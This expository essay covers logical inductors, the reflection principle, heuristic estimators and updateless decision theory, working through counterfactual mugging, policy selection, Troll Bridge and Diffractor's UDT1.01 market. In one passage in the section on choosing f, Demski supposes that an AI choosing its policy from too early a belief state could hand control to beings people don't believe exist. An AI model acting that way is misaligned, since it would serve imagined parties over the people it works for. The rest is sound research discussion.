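We can't detect this from the theorems because both sides of each formula are beliefs held on day n. They compare the current price with the price the reasoner *expects* to have later, which may differ from the one it will have. Even a reasoner with the sensible price of 50% is half a dollar from the true value on every digit.

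### Reasons not to trust a later self

Philosophers were discussing this kind of trust long before logical induction. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*:

Pr_now(A, given that Pr_later(A) = r) = r.

If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain an 80% chance, then under that supposition you should give it 80% today. Van Fraassen supported the principle by arguing that a bookie who knows how your present beliefs differ from the ones you expect to have can arrange a series of bets on which you are sure to lose money overall.

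The best-known counterexamples involve later beliefs that you have good reason to distrust. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people nearly certain they can fly. If you suppose that you will take it and become 99% sure you can fly, you shouldn't now think it 99% likely that you will be able to. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. You are certain today that you had spaghetti for dinner, but in a year you will remember only that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten. You can predict that your probability will fall from 1 to about 0.1, but that gives you no reason to lower it now.

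A logical inductor can't keep forgetting in this way. The deductive process never removes a sentence from its list, so if the price of a proven sentence kept falling to 0.1, a trader could keep buying it at a sure profit.

The drug has a counterpart for logical inductors. Suppose someone changes a logical inductor's program so that all its prices are 0 on day 200 and normal again on day 201. On day 100 it prices φ at 50 cents, and it has worked out what its program will do on day 200. It therefore expects a price of 0 for that day, and "no expected net update" fails by 50 cents. The reasoner is right not to defer to the day-200 price, which will be meaningless. The criterion allows this because the change affects only one day. The theorems give no date by which they must hold, so they leave room for some justified exceptions to reflection.

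Abram Demski's forum post *Radical Probabilism* (2020) discusses the related question of what counts as a reasonable update. In the standard Bayesian account, a reasoner becomes certain of a new fact and replaces each of its probabilities with its old conditional probability given that fact. Richard Jeffrey, from whom the post takes its title, argued that experience often doesn't work this way. If you glimpse a piece of cloth by candlelight, your probability that it is green might go from 30% to 70%, but you may not have become certain of any sentence describing the glimpse.

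Demski connects this view to logical induction, where prices change because the reasoner has thought for longer. The prices on day 200 may not equal the prices on day 100 conditional on any sentence e. The reasoner can still require that its later probabilities average out to its present ones. If you give green 30% before glimpsing the cloth, you should expect to give it 30% on average afterwards, even if you can't say what you might see. Demski applies this only to beliefs reached by a way of thinking that the reasoner endorses, not to beliefs caused by a drug or an accident.

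### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

A logical inductor's expected drift disappears only in the limit. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a different kind of reasoner could avoid this drift from the first step. Their *heuristic estimator* G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set Π of arguments about it, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it relies on the arguments it receives and doesn't look for its own. But the arguments needn't be proofs, and further arguments can change the estimate.

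In the main example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit should be estimated as 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

The first property they consider is *iterated estimation*. For every expression Y, every set of arguments Π and every smaller set Π′ contained in it,

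G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

When G has seen only the first proof, it must expect its estimate after the second to be 90.5. The actual next estimate is 90, but G shouldn't be able to predict the fall. This requirement resembles the condition of no expected net update, except that the equality is exact and holds for every set of arguments, however small.

The second property, *error orthogonality*, is closer to the version under conditionals. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

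G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is the estimate of X, which is based on arguments that G had already used to estimate Y. If the product had a positive expected value, a high estimate of X would be a sign that the estimate of Y was too low, and G should have corrected for that.

The reasoner that expected to be overconfident has the first property but not the second. Its later price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and it expects φ to be true 70% of the time when the price is 0.9 and 30% of the time when it is 0.1. Its expected error is −0.2 in one case and +0.2 in the other, which averages to 0. But if we multiply each error by the later price, the average is 0.5 × (−0.2 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1) = −0.08.

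Christiano and colleagues don't construct a satisfactory estimator with these properties, and they see two difficulties in using the properties to find one. First, G might satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule that returns its current estimate whenever it is asked to estimate its later one. The equation would then hold even if the current estimate was poor. They don't know whether such a rule could be added to any estimator that already handles sums correctly and respects proofs. If it could, the new properties would hardly narrow the choice of estimator. Second, the properties concern G's estimates of its own output, so they give little guidance on how G should answer simple questions.

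They therefore try a test that doesn't apply G to its own estimates. An estimator f is *X-accurate* over a distribution of expressions if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is 0, so adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce its average squared error. For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b has an average error of 0, but it isn't a-accurate, because its error is 2a and the average of 2a × a is 2. Adding 2a to the estimate would make it exact.

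Even this test is hard to pass when G has to combine arguments. For example, the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean 0 is a sum with one term for every way of pairing up the variables. There are 3 ways to pair up four variables and 654,729,075 ways to pair up twenty. Two arguments might each use a shortcut to add up some of the terms. To combine the two partial sums accurately by linear regression, G needs to know how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

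They conjecture, but haven't proved, that no efficient method can combine two such arguments with perfect accuracy. An approximate method based on sampling works if the partial sums are different enough. Their bound on its running time becomes enormous when the sums are nearly the same, and whether some method avoids this is an open question.

Their second case is the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Christiano and colleagues combine three rough estimates of the permanent, again by linear regression. The combined estimate is accurate over random tables. But it is slightly negative for a 3-by-3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, even though a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. A more natural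 way of combining the estimates avoids negative answers for such tables but isn't accurate in the required sense.

Accuracy also depends on the distribution of expressions you choose, which seems arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't replace the first two properties. They still think a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but they don't have a formal version of this idea that satisfies them.

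Another problem is that someone may choose the arguments to push the estimate in one direction. In the square-root example, suppose G sees only the proofs for √101 and √104, whose sixth digits are 5 and 9. Its estimate rises from 90 to 5 + 9 + 18 × 4.5 = 95, although the true sum is 78. G handles each proof correctly, but anyone who knew how the proofs were chosen could have predicted the rise. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether G should have to notice the selection or we should judge the quality of arguments separately, for instance by penalising long ones that merely carry out part of the calculation.

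## Choosing a policy with an early belief state

In a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, an agent that acts on its newest beliefs does worse than it could, even though later beliefs usually rest on more thinking than earlier ones. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* gives a version that replaces the usual coin toss with a digit of π. The version here has smaller stakes.

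Omega, a very reliable predictor, computes a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 10 dollars if the digit had been even. Suppose Omega asks for the money, and the agent has already worked out that the digit is even. Paying would cost it 10 dollars and gain it nothing, so an agent that acts on its newest beliefs refuses.

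Its earlier beliefs may favour paying. Let p be the probability that the agent gave to "the digit is odd" before it could do the calculation. At that time, the plan of paying when asked was worth

100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10 dollars,

and the plan of refusing was worth nothing. If p was 0.5, the plan to pay was worth 45 dollars. It was the better plan whenever p was above 1/11, or about 9%.

So the early belief doesn't have to be accurate. A baseless price of 90 cents leads to the same choice as the sensible price of 50 cents. But if the early price is 5 cents, the plan to pay seems to lose 4.50 dollars on average, so the agent refuses. About half of such digits are odd, so this agent gives up an average of 45 dollars per meeting with Omega.

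An agent could sign a contract with Omega on day 100, but Omega may not turn up until much later. Suppose instead that the agent must write a program to face Omega in its place, and the program will have plenty of time to compute the digit. If the agent can't compute the digit itself, it will write a program that pays. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that if an agent betting on digits of π wants to act as it would have programmed itself to act, it seems to need a fixed set of early probabilities. It would have to keep paying Omega even when the digit had become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

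A commenter on that post objected that the problem isn't well defined when the coin is a mathematical fact. If the digit is even, it isn't odd in any consistent world, so it's hard to say what Omega would have done if it were odd. We can avoid this difficulty by using a predictor that hasn't learned the digit.

### Two obstacles and two attempts

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes such a case. The agent takes either 5 or 10 dollars. It can see a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor is much more powerful than the agent in other ways, but can't see the bit yet. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 dollars when the bit is 0.

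If the reward is 100 dollars, an agent that takes 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when the bit is 1 gets 5 or 110 dollars, which averages 57.50. An agent that decides after looking at the bit always takes the 10, because when the bit is 0 there is no reward, and when the bit is 1 the agent can't change what it would have done with a 0. Each choice looks right at the time, but the agent averages only 10 dollars.

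Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer a question, because if she refused only when she had something to hide, refusing would reveal that she had a secret.

In ordinary probability theory, an updateless agent handles such cases by going back to its *prior*, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices aren't its day-1 prices conditioned on what it has learned since.

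Garrabrant's other obstacle is that an agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars, with no predictor involved, and chooses whichever has the higher expected value according to a logical inductor. It may take the 5 forever. A rich trader can place bets, conditional on the agent taking the 10, that push the expected value of doing so below 5. The agent then takes the 5 and the bets are void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat them every day.

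The usual remedy is *exploration*, occasionally taking an action at random, which lets the agent find out that the 10 dollars are there. But the agent then learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. If a predictor pays the agent when it can foresee that the agent will take the 5, a random choice of the 5 earns no payment, so the agent learns to take the 10.

One early attempt to recover a prior used *universal inductors*, which are logical inductors that assign probabilities to infinite strings of bits and have no deductive process. Facts enter only when the reasoner conditions on them, so an agent could try going back to the probabilities it had before conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic. This doesn't make the digits of π uncertain again, because a short program generates them and a universal inductor that has run for long enough predicts them from the pattern alone. It can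 still be unsure which theory describes the string, but not about the result of a calculation it has had time to do.

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) proposes comparing strategies by their average earnings instead. The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems and has a finite list of strategies. Each time, it calculates what each strategy would have earned on average so far and switches if another strategy is ahead of its current one by more than a margin ε. If these averages converge and the effects of early mistakes fade, the agent's own average ends up within ε of the best strategy's. When Omega uses a new digit of π each time, always paying earns about 45 dollars per round and always refusing earns nothing, so the agent learns to pay even though it can compute every digit.

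The method needs reliable information about what the other strategies would have earned. It also depends on which sequence a problem belongs to. If the sequence includes only the rounds with even digits, always paying loses $10 per round, so the agent learns to refuse, even though Omega makes the same request as in the full sequence. Demski notes that the sequence takes over the role of a prior, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for.

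### Letting an earlier day choose the rule

Later in 2017, Demski proposed using the logical inductor's own early prices as the prior. He sketched the idea in *Predictable Exploration* and worked it out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. To act on day n, an agent first runs the inductor to a much earlier day f(n), such as the logarithm of n, and uses that day's prices to choose a rule. Then it runs the inductor on to day n, feeds the new prices into the rule, and takes the resulting action.

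A rule is a program that turns day-n prices into an action. "Take the action that looks best on day n" is a rule, and so is "pay Omega whatever the prices are". The early prices can therefore leave most questions to the later ones and still fix the answer to Omega. (In this section f looks back from day n to an earlier day, whereas a deferral function looks ahead.)

Write m for f(n) and S_n for the list of rules considered for day n. The agent looks for the rule r in S_n with the highest value of

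E_m(U(x), given that f(x) = m and the agent uses rule r on day x),

where U(x) is what the agent gets on day x. The formula refers to an unspecified day x because sentences that mention n itself may be too long to have a price on day m. Suppose f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, and n is 1,048,576. Then m is 20, and x could be any day from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The agent chooses a rule that looks good for that whole range of days, but the rule can use the prices of sentences about the actual day when it runs.

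Occasionally, the agent instead picks a rule from the list at random. It makes this choice using sentences that refer to their own prices, which the inductor can't predict on day m. But by day n, other agents can work out which rule it picked, so the agent learns what happens when others can foresee its behaviour.

*Predictable Exploration* explains why the agent should experiment with rules rather than single actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who predictably cooperates in an experiment invites the other to defect, and so learns that cooperation is a bad idea. The player may do better by testing the rule "cooperate slightly more often than I expect the other player to", because an opponent that can foresee the rule has a reason to cooperate.

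The list of rules has to grow, or it might never include the best one. But if it grows too fast, most of the rules will be so new that the early prices give poor estimates of their value, and choosing the highest estimate will favour rules whose value is overestimated. If 1,000 rules are each worth 5 dollars, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 dollar, the highest estimate will be about 8.20 dollars.

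A trader can correct this if the overestimate is systematic. Suppose the chosen rule is always worth δ less than its estimate. The trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices, so it can't bet against only the top rule. Instead, it bets against every rule whose estimate is within ε of the top, where ε is smaller than δ, and profits from the difference. It has to get through the list of rules in the time available on day m. Demski thinks a list that grows slowly enough would work, but he doesn't calculate the rate.

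Demski also assumes an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit, while the usual definition only rules out exploitation by polynomial-time traders. This helps because the early day is so much earlier than the day of the decision. On day 20, a trader allowed m³ steps on day m has 8,000 steps, while a trader allowed 2^m steps has about a million, which is roughly the number of the decision day. He relies on the stronger traders for his claim that the early market will eventually have good beliefs about the sentences it needs.

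Every result about the procedure holds only eventually. Suppose the inductor's prices for some kind of problem become sensible on day 800. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent starts choosing sensible rules on day 640,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it starts on day 2^800, a number with 241 digits.

### Problems it solves in the limit

With enough time, the agent pays Omega, as long as the market on day f(n) can't yet determine the digit. It also takes 10 dollars over 5, because it has learned from its experiments what each rule earns.

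*Agent Simulates Predictor* is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. Here the agent can think for longer than the predictor and work out what the predictor did. Once it knows what is in the closed box, taking both boxes always gives it $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. The predictor can learn that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty.

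If the agent chooses its rule early enough for the predictor to take the choice into account, the contents of the closed box depend on the rule. The agent then adopts the rule of taking only the closed box, and keeps to it after working out the prediction. This requires the early market to trust the predictor before it can reproduce the predictor's calculation. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* argues that a logical inductor probably passes through such a period, since it can learn to trust a stronger reasoner's results before it can check them.

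In *XOR blackmail*, a reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent whose rule is to refuse gets the letter only when disaster has struck, while an agent whose rule is to pay gets it only when there has been no disaster. The rule changes what the letter is evidence of but not how often disasters happen, so paying only loses money. If disasters have a probability of 1% and the blackmailer demands 1,000 dollars, a rule of paying costs 990 dollars on average. The agent eventually settles on refusing.

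Sometimes the early prices have to leave the agent uncertain whether it exists. Suppose a gardener will run an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. Once it knows it exists, it has no reason to plant anything. The procedure therefore selects the right rule, which is to plant flowers, only if the agent chooses its rule before it can infer from its axioms or sense data that the gardener ran it.

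### Too early and too late

Each of these conclusions depends on f. Suppose an agent meets Omega on day 1,048,576, the digit is even, and the market first computes it on day 2,000. Suppose again that prices are sensible from day 800 on.

| f(n) | Day that chooses the rule | Beliefs on that day | Answer to Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 524,288 | the digit is even | refuses |
| √n | 1,024 | odd and even equally likely | pays |
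| log₂ n | 20 | no better than chance | could be either |

If f grows too fast, the early market has already learned the digit, which the agent should not know when it chooses its rule. If f grows too slowly, the agent relies on prices like the 5 cents that led it to refuse. There may also be no good day in between. If the market could work out the digit on day 500, the agent would have to choose its rule both before day 500 and after day 800.

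Demski accepts this trade-off as real. An agent that wants to pay Omega for digits that are easier to compute has to use a cruder belief state, which gives weight to stranger possibilities. He is less happy that his method gives no help in choosing f, and calls it "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The theorems about logical inductors don't help with that choice either, because they don't specify a time by which prices are sensible.

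In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier state to settle the question. The agent would use the inductor's prices on day f(f(n)) to choose how to use those of day f(n), and then use the day f(n) prices to choose how to use those of day n. With the square root, our agent would use the prices of day 32 to choose how to use those of day 1,024. With the logarithm, it would use the prices of day 4 to choose how to use those of day 20.

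Demski replied that it seems better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which things an agent should be updateless about. An AI that chooses its policy with too early a belief state could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, because its early beliefs still treat them as possible. If it uses too late a state, it could miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto added that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but give more influence to a state that is likely to choose badly. He thinks "too chaotic" just means that the agent has learned too little, and that no general method can determine in advance how much it should learn. In his view, we can only look for choices of f that work for beliefs like ours in a world like ours.

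Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then how to respond to them. Demski answered that the market's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. The agent can respond to a fact in many other ways, so he has it choose among rules.

### Troll Bridge

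In one problem, no choice of f helps. An agent can stay on its side of a river and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. But a troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, and then the agent gets 0. The agent should cross, since the bridge is safe if the agent does so on purpose.

An agent that starts out pessimistic will never discover this. It crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time, so its experience confirms its pessimism. Demski, who credits the main ideas to Sam Eisenstat, argues that a more optimistic starting belief doesn't solve the problem, because the agent will eventually reason its way to not crossing.

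The argument uses *Löb's theorem*, by which a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove C if it can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true". Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0", where n is large. The agent can reason as follows.

Suppose that C has a proof by day f(n), and that the agent crosses. The market's expected payoff on that day is 0 for crossing and 5 for staying, so the agent chooses a rule that says to stay. It must therefore be crossing because it is exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. This shows that if C has a proof by day f(n), then C is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove C without that assumption. It therefore expects to get 0 if it crosses, and it stays except when exploring.

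This argument doesn't show that the bridge is dangerous for an agent that wants to cross. The proof works because the agent would act on it. Once the agent stops choosing to cross, it crosses only when exploring, so C is also true. In Demski's longer post *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting its reward each time, and then find the proof and stop.

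A slower f only delays the day the agent stops crossing. If the market finds the proof on its day 1,000, an agent that uses the logarithm keeps crossing until about day 2^1000. With Omega, a slower f lets the agent pay for more digits, and an agent with a suitable f can go on paying forever as the digits get harder. On the bridge, however, every f that keeps growing eventually reaches the day the market finds the proof. An f that stopped growing at 999 would avoid the proof, but the agent would then choose its rules with day-999 prices forever.

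Demski says he hasn't checked this proof in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it, and warned that the argument has to be very careful about how large n must be and how it uses Löb's theorem. He suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth is determined to cross. Demski replied that if a price jumps to 1 as soon as a proof appears, such a trader loses all its wealth when the deductive process proves that crossing is bad. He agreed that an inductor that comes to believe proofs quickly but not immediately might behave differently.

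Demski later came to think the fault lay in how the agent evaluates its options. The proof assumes that an agent won't cross if it can prove that crossing goes badly. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he lets the value an agent expects from an action, considered as a choice, differ from the value it expects given that it takes the action. An agent could then accept C and still consider crossing a good choice. This removes the obstacle without a better f, but it only permits crossing and doesn't guarantee it.

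### Deciding before anyone else

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski became more critical of policy selection, his attempt to extend updateless decision theory (UDT) to logical inductors. One of his complaints is that early beliefs lack guarantees. They don't have to be right about everything, because the agent can use them to choose a rule of thinking for longer before settling on anything else. But to choose that rule when it should, the agent needs early beliefs that reflect how poor they are.

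A logical inductor may fail to do so, since it can expect a badly wrong price to stay the same. If it priced "the digit is odd" at 5 cents, it would then expect no gain from waiting and would settle on a rule of refusing Omega. Demski would like early beliefs to reflect all the conclusions that later thinking might reach, so that a rule chosen early responds well to each of them. He knew of no method that produced such beliefs.

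He also complains that once the agent has chosen a rule, it can't revise the choice. In his 2017 post, he had suggested that a clever rule might examine other rules and copy the better ones, but nothing ensures that the early state chooses such a rule.

The situation gets worse when several agents decide early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Say going straight while the other swerves is worth 10 dollars, swerving is worth 0, and a crash costs each driver 100 dollars. If one driver can commit to going straight before the other decides, the other does best to swerve. This gives an updateless agent an advantage over one that responds to whatever it learns.

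Two updateless agents each want to commit first. Let q be the early probability that the other driver will give way. Committing to go straight is worth 10q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive when q is above 10/11. If q is 0.95 in both early belief states, both agents commit and crash. With Omega, an agent that trusts a bad early belief misses a profitable deal, but here it can lose far more than it hoped to win. Demski points out that both agents are trying to make a harder decision with less thought, since choosing a whole rule is harder than choosing one action. In his view, agents usually learn to coordinate by observing or imagining each other's behavior, and an agent that commits before doing so gives up that chance.

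Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) develops this criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it responds to each fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which later actions may depend on which facts. If it lets the agent respond to what other agents do, they may exploit this, and if it doesn't, the agent may end up in a conflict. No rule for making this decision works for all starting beliefs, so updateless agents that start from different beliefs may fail to coordinate.

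Another commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but always use the results of their calculations. Such an agent would pay Omega when the outcome depends on an ordinary coin toss and refuse when it depends on a digit of π. It would never have to consult a chaotic early market about mathematics, and thinking more clearly would never put it at a disadvantage by its own standards. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money in muggings like Omega's, but doubted that such muggings would be common.

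Soto also expected the exact mugging to be rare, but thought bargaining between agents might create similar situations. He questioned whether we can draw a sharp line between observation and calculation. He was more worried that other agents might not follow the same policy. An agent that always acts on its latest calculations will give way to one that has credibly committed not to. Soto saw no strong reason to expect every powerful agent to give up that advantage.

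## Early beliefs about questions nobody has asked yet

A later self that consults the prices of day 100 may find that day 100 has no price for its question. Policy selection avoids some of this trouble because the early market judges rules for a whole range of days at once. But an agent may also want its earlier self's opinion of one particular situation, and there are far more possible situations than a list can hold. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, takes up this problem in a series of posts that adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing time. (Diffractor is the pen name of Alex Appel, Kosoy's co-author on the infra-Bayesian market.)

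On day n, a standard logical inductor runs a number of traders at most polynomial in n, and each places an order of polynomial length, so their orders can mention only polynomially many sentences. Suppose the orders on day 100 can mention 100³ = 1,000,000 sentences, and 100 yes-or-no facts describe the agent's situation. There are 2^100 possible situations, or about 10^30. For each one the agent could ask, "If I take action A here, how does that change my expected utility?" The orders can cover fewer than one in 10^24 of these questions, and all the others have price 0.

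Planning further ahead doesn't close the gap. Diffractor points out that if the agent also plans for the results of its own calculations, working out a response to each result produces more results that it hasn't planned for.

A simpler version of the problem is to predict an infinite sequence of bits. On day n, a logical inductor's prices tend to be decent for an initial stretch of bits whose length is polynomial in n, and for bits at positions that follow an easy pattern, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its prices for other bits may be garbage.

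Instead of storing a list of probabilities, the reasoner can use a program that takes a position in the sequence and returns a probability. These probabilities are beliefs on demand, because the program computes each one when somebody asks for it. As the days pass, the reasoner gets better programs instead of longer lists. The program needs a time limit, and natural choices include the number of digits in the position, the square of that number, and the position itself. For bit number 145,253,846, these limits allow 9 steps, 81 steps, and about 145 million steps.

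Scott Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* already defines an inductor that always has an answer. The definition requires a program that gives, for any day and any finite string, the probability that the infinite sequence begins with that string. This determines the probability that any given bit is 1, but finding it directly means adding up the probabilities of all the strings that end at that bit with a 1, and for bit 100 there are 2^99 of them. The definition doesn't limit how long the early self can spend computing an answer, and an agent that consults an early self has reason to want a limit.

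### How long the early self may think

Suppose Omega asks for 10 dollars because the trillionth digit of π is even, and the agent refers the question to its day-100 self. If the day-100 self gets a year to answer, it can compute the digit and will refuse to pay. The agent then does no better than one that acts on its newest beliefs. But the day-100 self needs some extra time for a long question, at least enough to read it.

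Diffractor proposes giving the early self thinking time proportional to the length of the question. Suppose it gets one second for each digit in the number that Omega names. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so a position a thousand times further out gets only three more seconds. Neither 13 nor 16 seconds is nearly enough to compute the digit of π at that position. The early self answers that odd and even are equally likely, and the agent pays.

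A moment is enough to work out that the third digit of π is 4 if you know that π begins 3.14, so the agent keeps its money when the question depends on that digit. But the agent should still pay in some cases where it knows the digit. Someone who knows π only as far as 3.14159 might want to commit now to paying when the question depends on a more distant digit, even if she later memorises it. Under the proposal she does pay, because her earlier self can't work out that digit in the time allowed.

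A question about a very long number can still be easy. If every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and every odd-numbered bit is 1, the early self can settle bit 206,892,346 by looking at the last digit of its position, so it should refuse a mugging over that bit too.

Dealing with other agents is another reason to keep the reasoning short. A weak agent may refuse to cooperate with a powerful one unless it can see that the powerful one will decide by quick, simple reasoning. The powerful agent can meet this condition by letting an early version of itself decide. Diffractor thinks that if a person needs a day to understand such a problem, a week to think about it is reasonable, while ten seconds would be unfair and a hundred years would defeat the purpose.

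How long the early self can think depends on how the question is written. In unary notation, which writes 5 as 11111, the number one billion takes a billion characters instead of ten. If Omega uses unary to ask about the billionth digit of π, the early self can work out the digit in roughly the time Omega takes to finish speaking, and the agent refuses to pay. Diffractor counts this as an advantage, because someone who wants the early self to think longer can encode the question inefficiently. It also means that whoever words the question has some control over whether the agent pays, because changing the notation can change the agent's decision about the same digit.

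A commenter objected that what matters is whether you trust that Omega hadn't worked out the digit before making its commitment and really would have paid, not computing time. That is a fair point about when a mugging is genuine, but even an agent that trusts Omega completely needs a probability from before it knew the digit to value the plan of paying.

### A market with infinitely many floors

A standard logical inductor can't price one sentence separately from the others. A trader's order for φ may depend on the price of any other sentence, so the market maker has to find all the day's prices together. It can do so because the day's orders mention only finitely many sentences.

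If traders could bet on every sentence, a trader could be a program that takes a sentence φ and a day n and outputs an order for φ, in time polynomial in n plus some multiple of φ's length. The order for φ may depend on the price of ψ, the order for ψ on the price of a third sentence, and so on without end. The market maker would then have to solve for infinitely many prices at once, which no program can do in general.

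Budgets also fail. The budgeter counts money in a bet as lost until a proof shows otherwise, so it would have to add up a trader's bets on all of the infinitely many other sentences to check whether the trader can afford its bet on φ.

Diffractor solves both problems by sorting the sentences by length. There are finitely many sentences of each length. Every day, a trader collects its money from a bank and then places bets on sentences in order of length, starting with the shortest. Its orders on sentences of length n may depend on that day's or earlier prices of sentences no longer than n, but not on any prices of longer sentences, even from earlier days.

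The market maker can now work upwards. To price a sentence of length 20 on day 100, it solves one finite problem for each of 20 floors on each of 100 days, or 2,000 problems. (It may need a few more to work out what traders have earned on longer sentences that have already been proved.)

Each floor also has its own budget, so the budgeter only has to check the finitely many bets on that floor. Suppose a trader arrives on floor 1 with 10 dollars. It spends 2 dollars on bets, leaves 3 dollars there for the next day, and carries 5 dollars upstairs. On floor 2 it can spend those 5 dollars and anything it left there the day before. If it spends everything on floor 2, it can't bet on longer sentences that day. When a proof arrives, the bank looks up how many shares of the sentence the trader bought and pays out on the ground floor the next day.

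These rules determine a price for every sentence on every day, whether or not anyone has computed it. On day 1,000,000, an agent can ask for the day-100 price of a sentence that nobody had thought of on day 100.

The computation is finite but slow. If sentences are written in a two-symbol alphabet, there may be as many as 2^40 sentences of length 40, about a trillion. The linear time limit applies to a trader's computation on a sentence, and the search for prices takes much longer, as it does in the original algorithm.

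### The general rule

Length is only one way to sort sentences. Diffractor's general version uses a *dependency structure*, which is a countably infinite, partially ordered set P with a function c that maps each sentence φ and day n to a member of P. We can think of each member as a batch of prices that the market maker finds together. An order for φ on day n may depend on the price of ψ on day m if c(φ, n) ≥ c(ψ, m). The structure must meet five conditions.

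| Condition | Exact statement | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Finite below | for every x in P, only finitely many y in P have y ≤ x | the market maker solves finitely many problems before it reaches a given batch |
| Unbounded upwards | for every x in P, some y in P has x < y | unspent money always has somewhere to go |
| Finite batches | for every x in P, the set of pairs (φ, n) with c(φ, n) = x is finite and not empty | each problem has finitely many unknown prices |
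| No time travel | if c(φ, n) ≥ c(ψ, m), then n ≥ m | prices never depend on later days |
| A ground floor each day | for every day n, one of that day's batches is ≤ all the others | the bank has a place to pay out |

In the hotel, a batch is one floor on one day, so c(φ, m) is the pair (length of φ, m). One batch is at or below another if its floor is no higher and its day is no later.

A trader now needs one program to write its orders and another to divide its unspent money among the batches immediately after the current one. From floor 7 on day 30, it can carry money up to floor 8 on the same day or leave it on floor 7 for day 31. To bring money back to the ground floor, a trader can buy shares in a long sentence that is obviously true. If it spends 5 dollars on 5 shares, it gets the 5 dollars back once the deductive process lists the sentence.

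### A later realisation can't correct the first guess

A logical inductor's present expectations match its expected later ones because a trader could otherwise profit by buying a cheap share and selling a claim on its higher later price. The restriction on prices gets in the way of this trade. In the hotel, sentences about the later price are longer than the sentences they describe, so they are on higher floors. A trader on the lower floor can't see what the claim costs, and once it is high enough to see both prices, it can no longer buy the cheaper share. It could buy the share before seeing the claim's price, but it would be gambling that the claim's price is higher.

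Merging the lowest floors would help a little. If all sentences of up to 200 characters share a floor, their prices can depend on one another, so the trade works among them. But the merged floor can contain only finitely many sentences, because otherwise the market maker would again have to solve for infinitely many prices.

An early self may therefore expect a type of negotiation to go badly but, when asked about a particular offer, realise that it would probably go well. Its estimate for that offer can't raise its earlier estimate for the type. Diffractor accepts this as part of having limited computation, since a reasoner can look only so far ahead before it gives an estimate.

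It does weaken the case for UDT1.01 itself. Diffractor had argued that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow a certain formula, because a trader could make a sure profit if the agent's expected gains from running an algorithm in some situation differed from the formula. That trader has to look at long sentences before it bets on short ones, so the argument doesn't work for this market. Diffractor hasn't found a way around this.

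### Strong claims that cost almost nothing

The early self also has to estimate how much an action in one situation matters in others. Such an estimate is called an influence measure, and UDT1.01 uses it when an action seems to affect the past or situations that didn't come about. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* relies on the agent having a limited budget for acting on such considerations.

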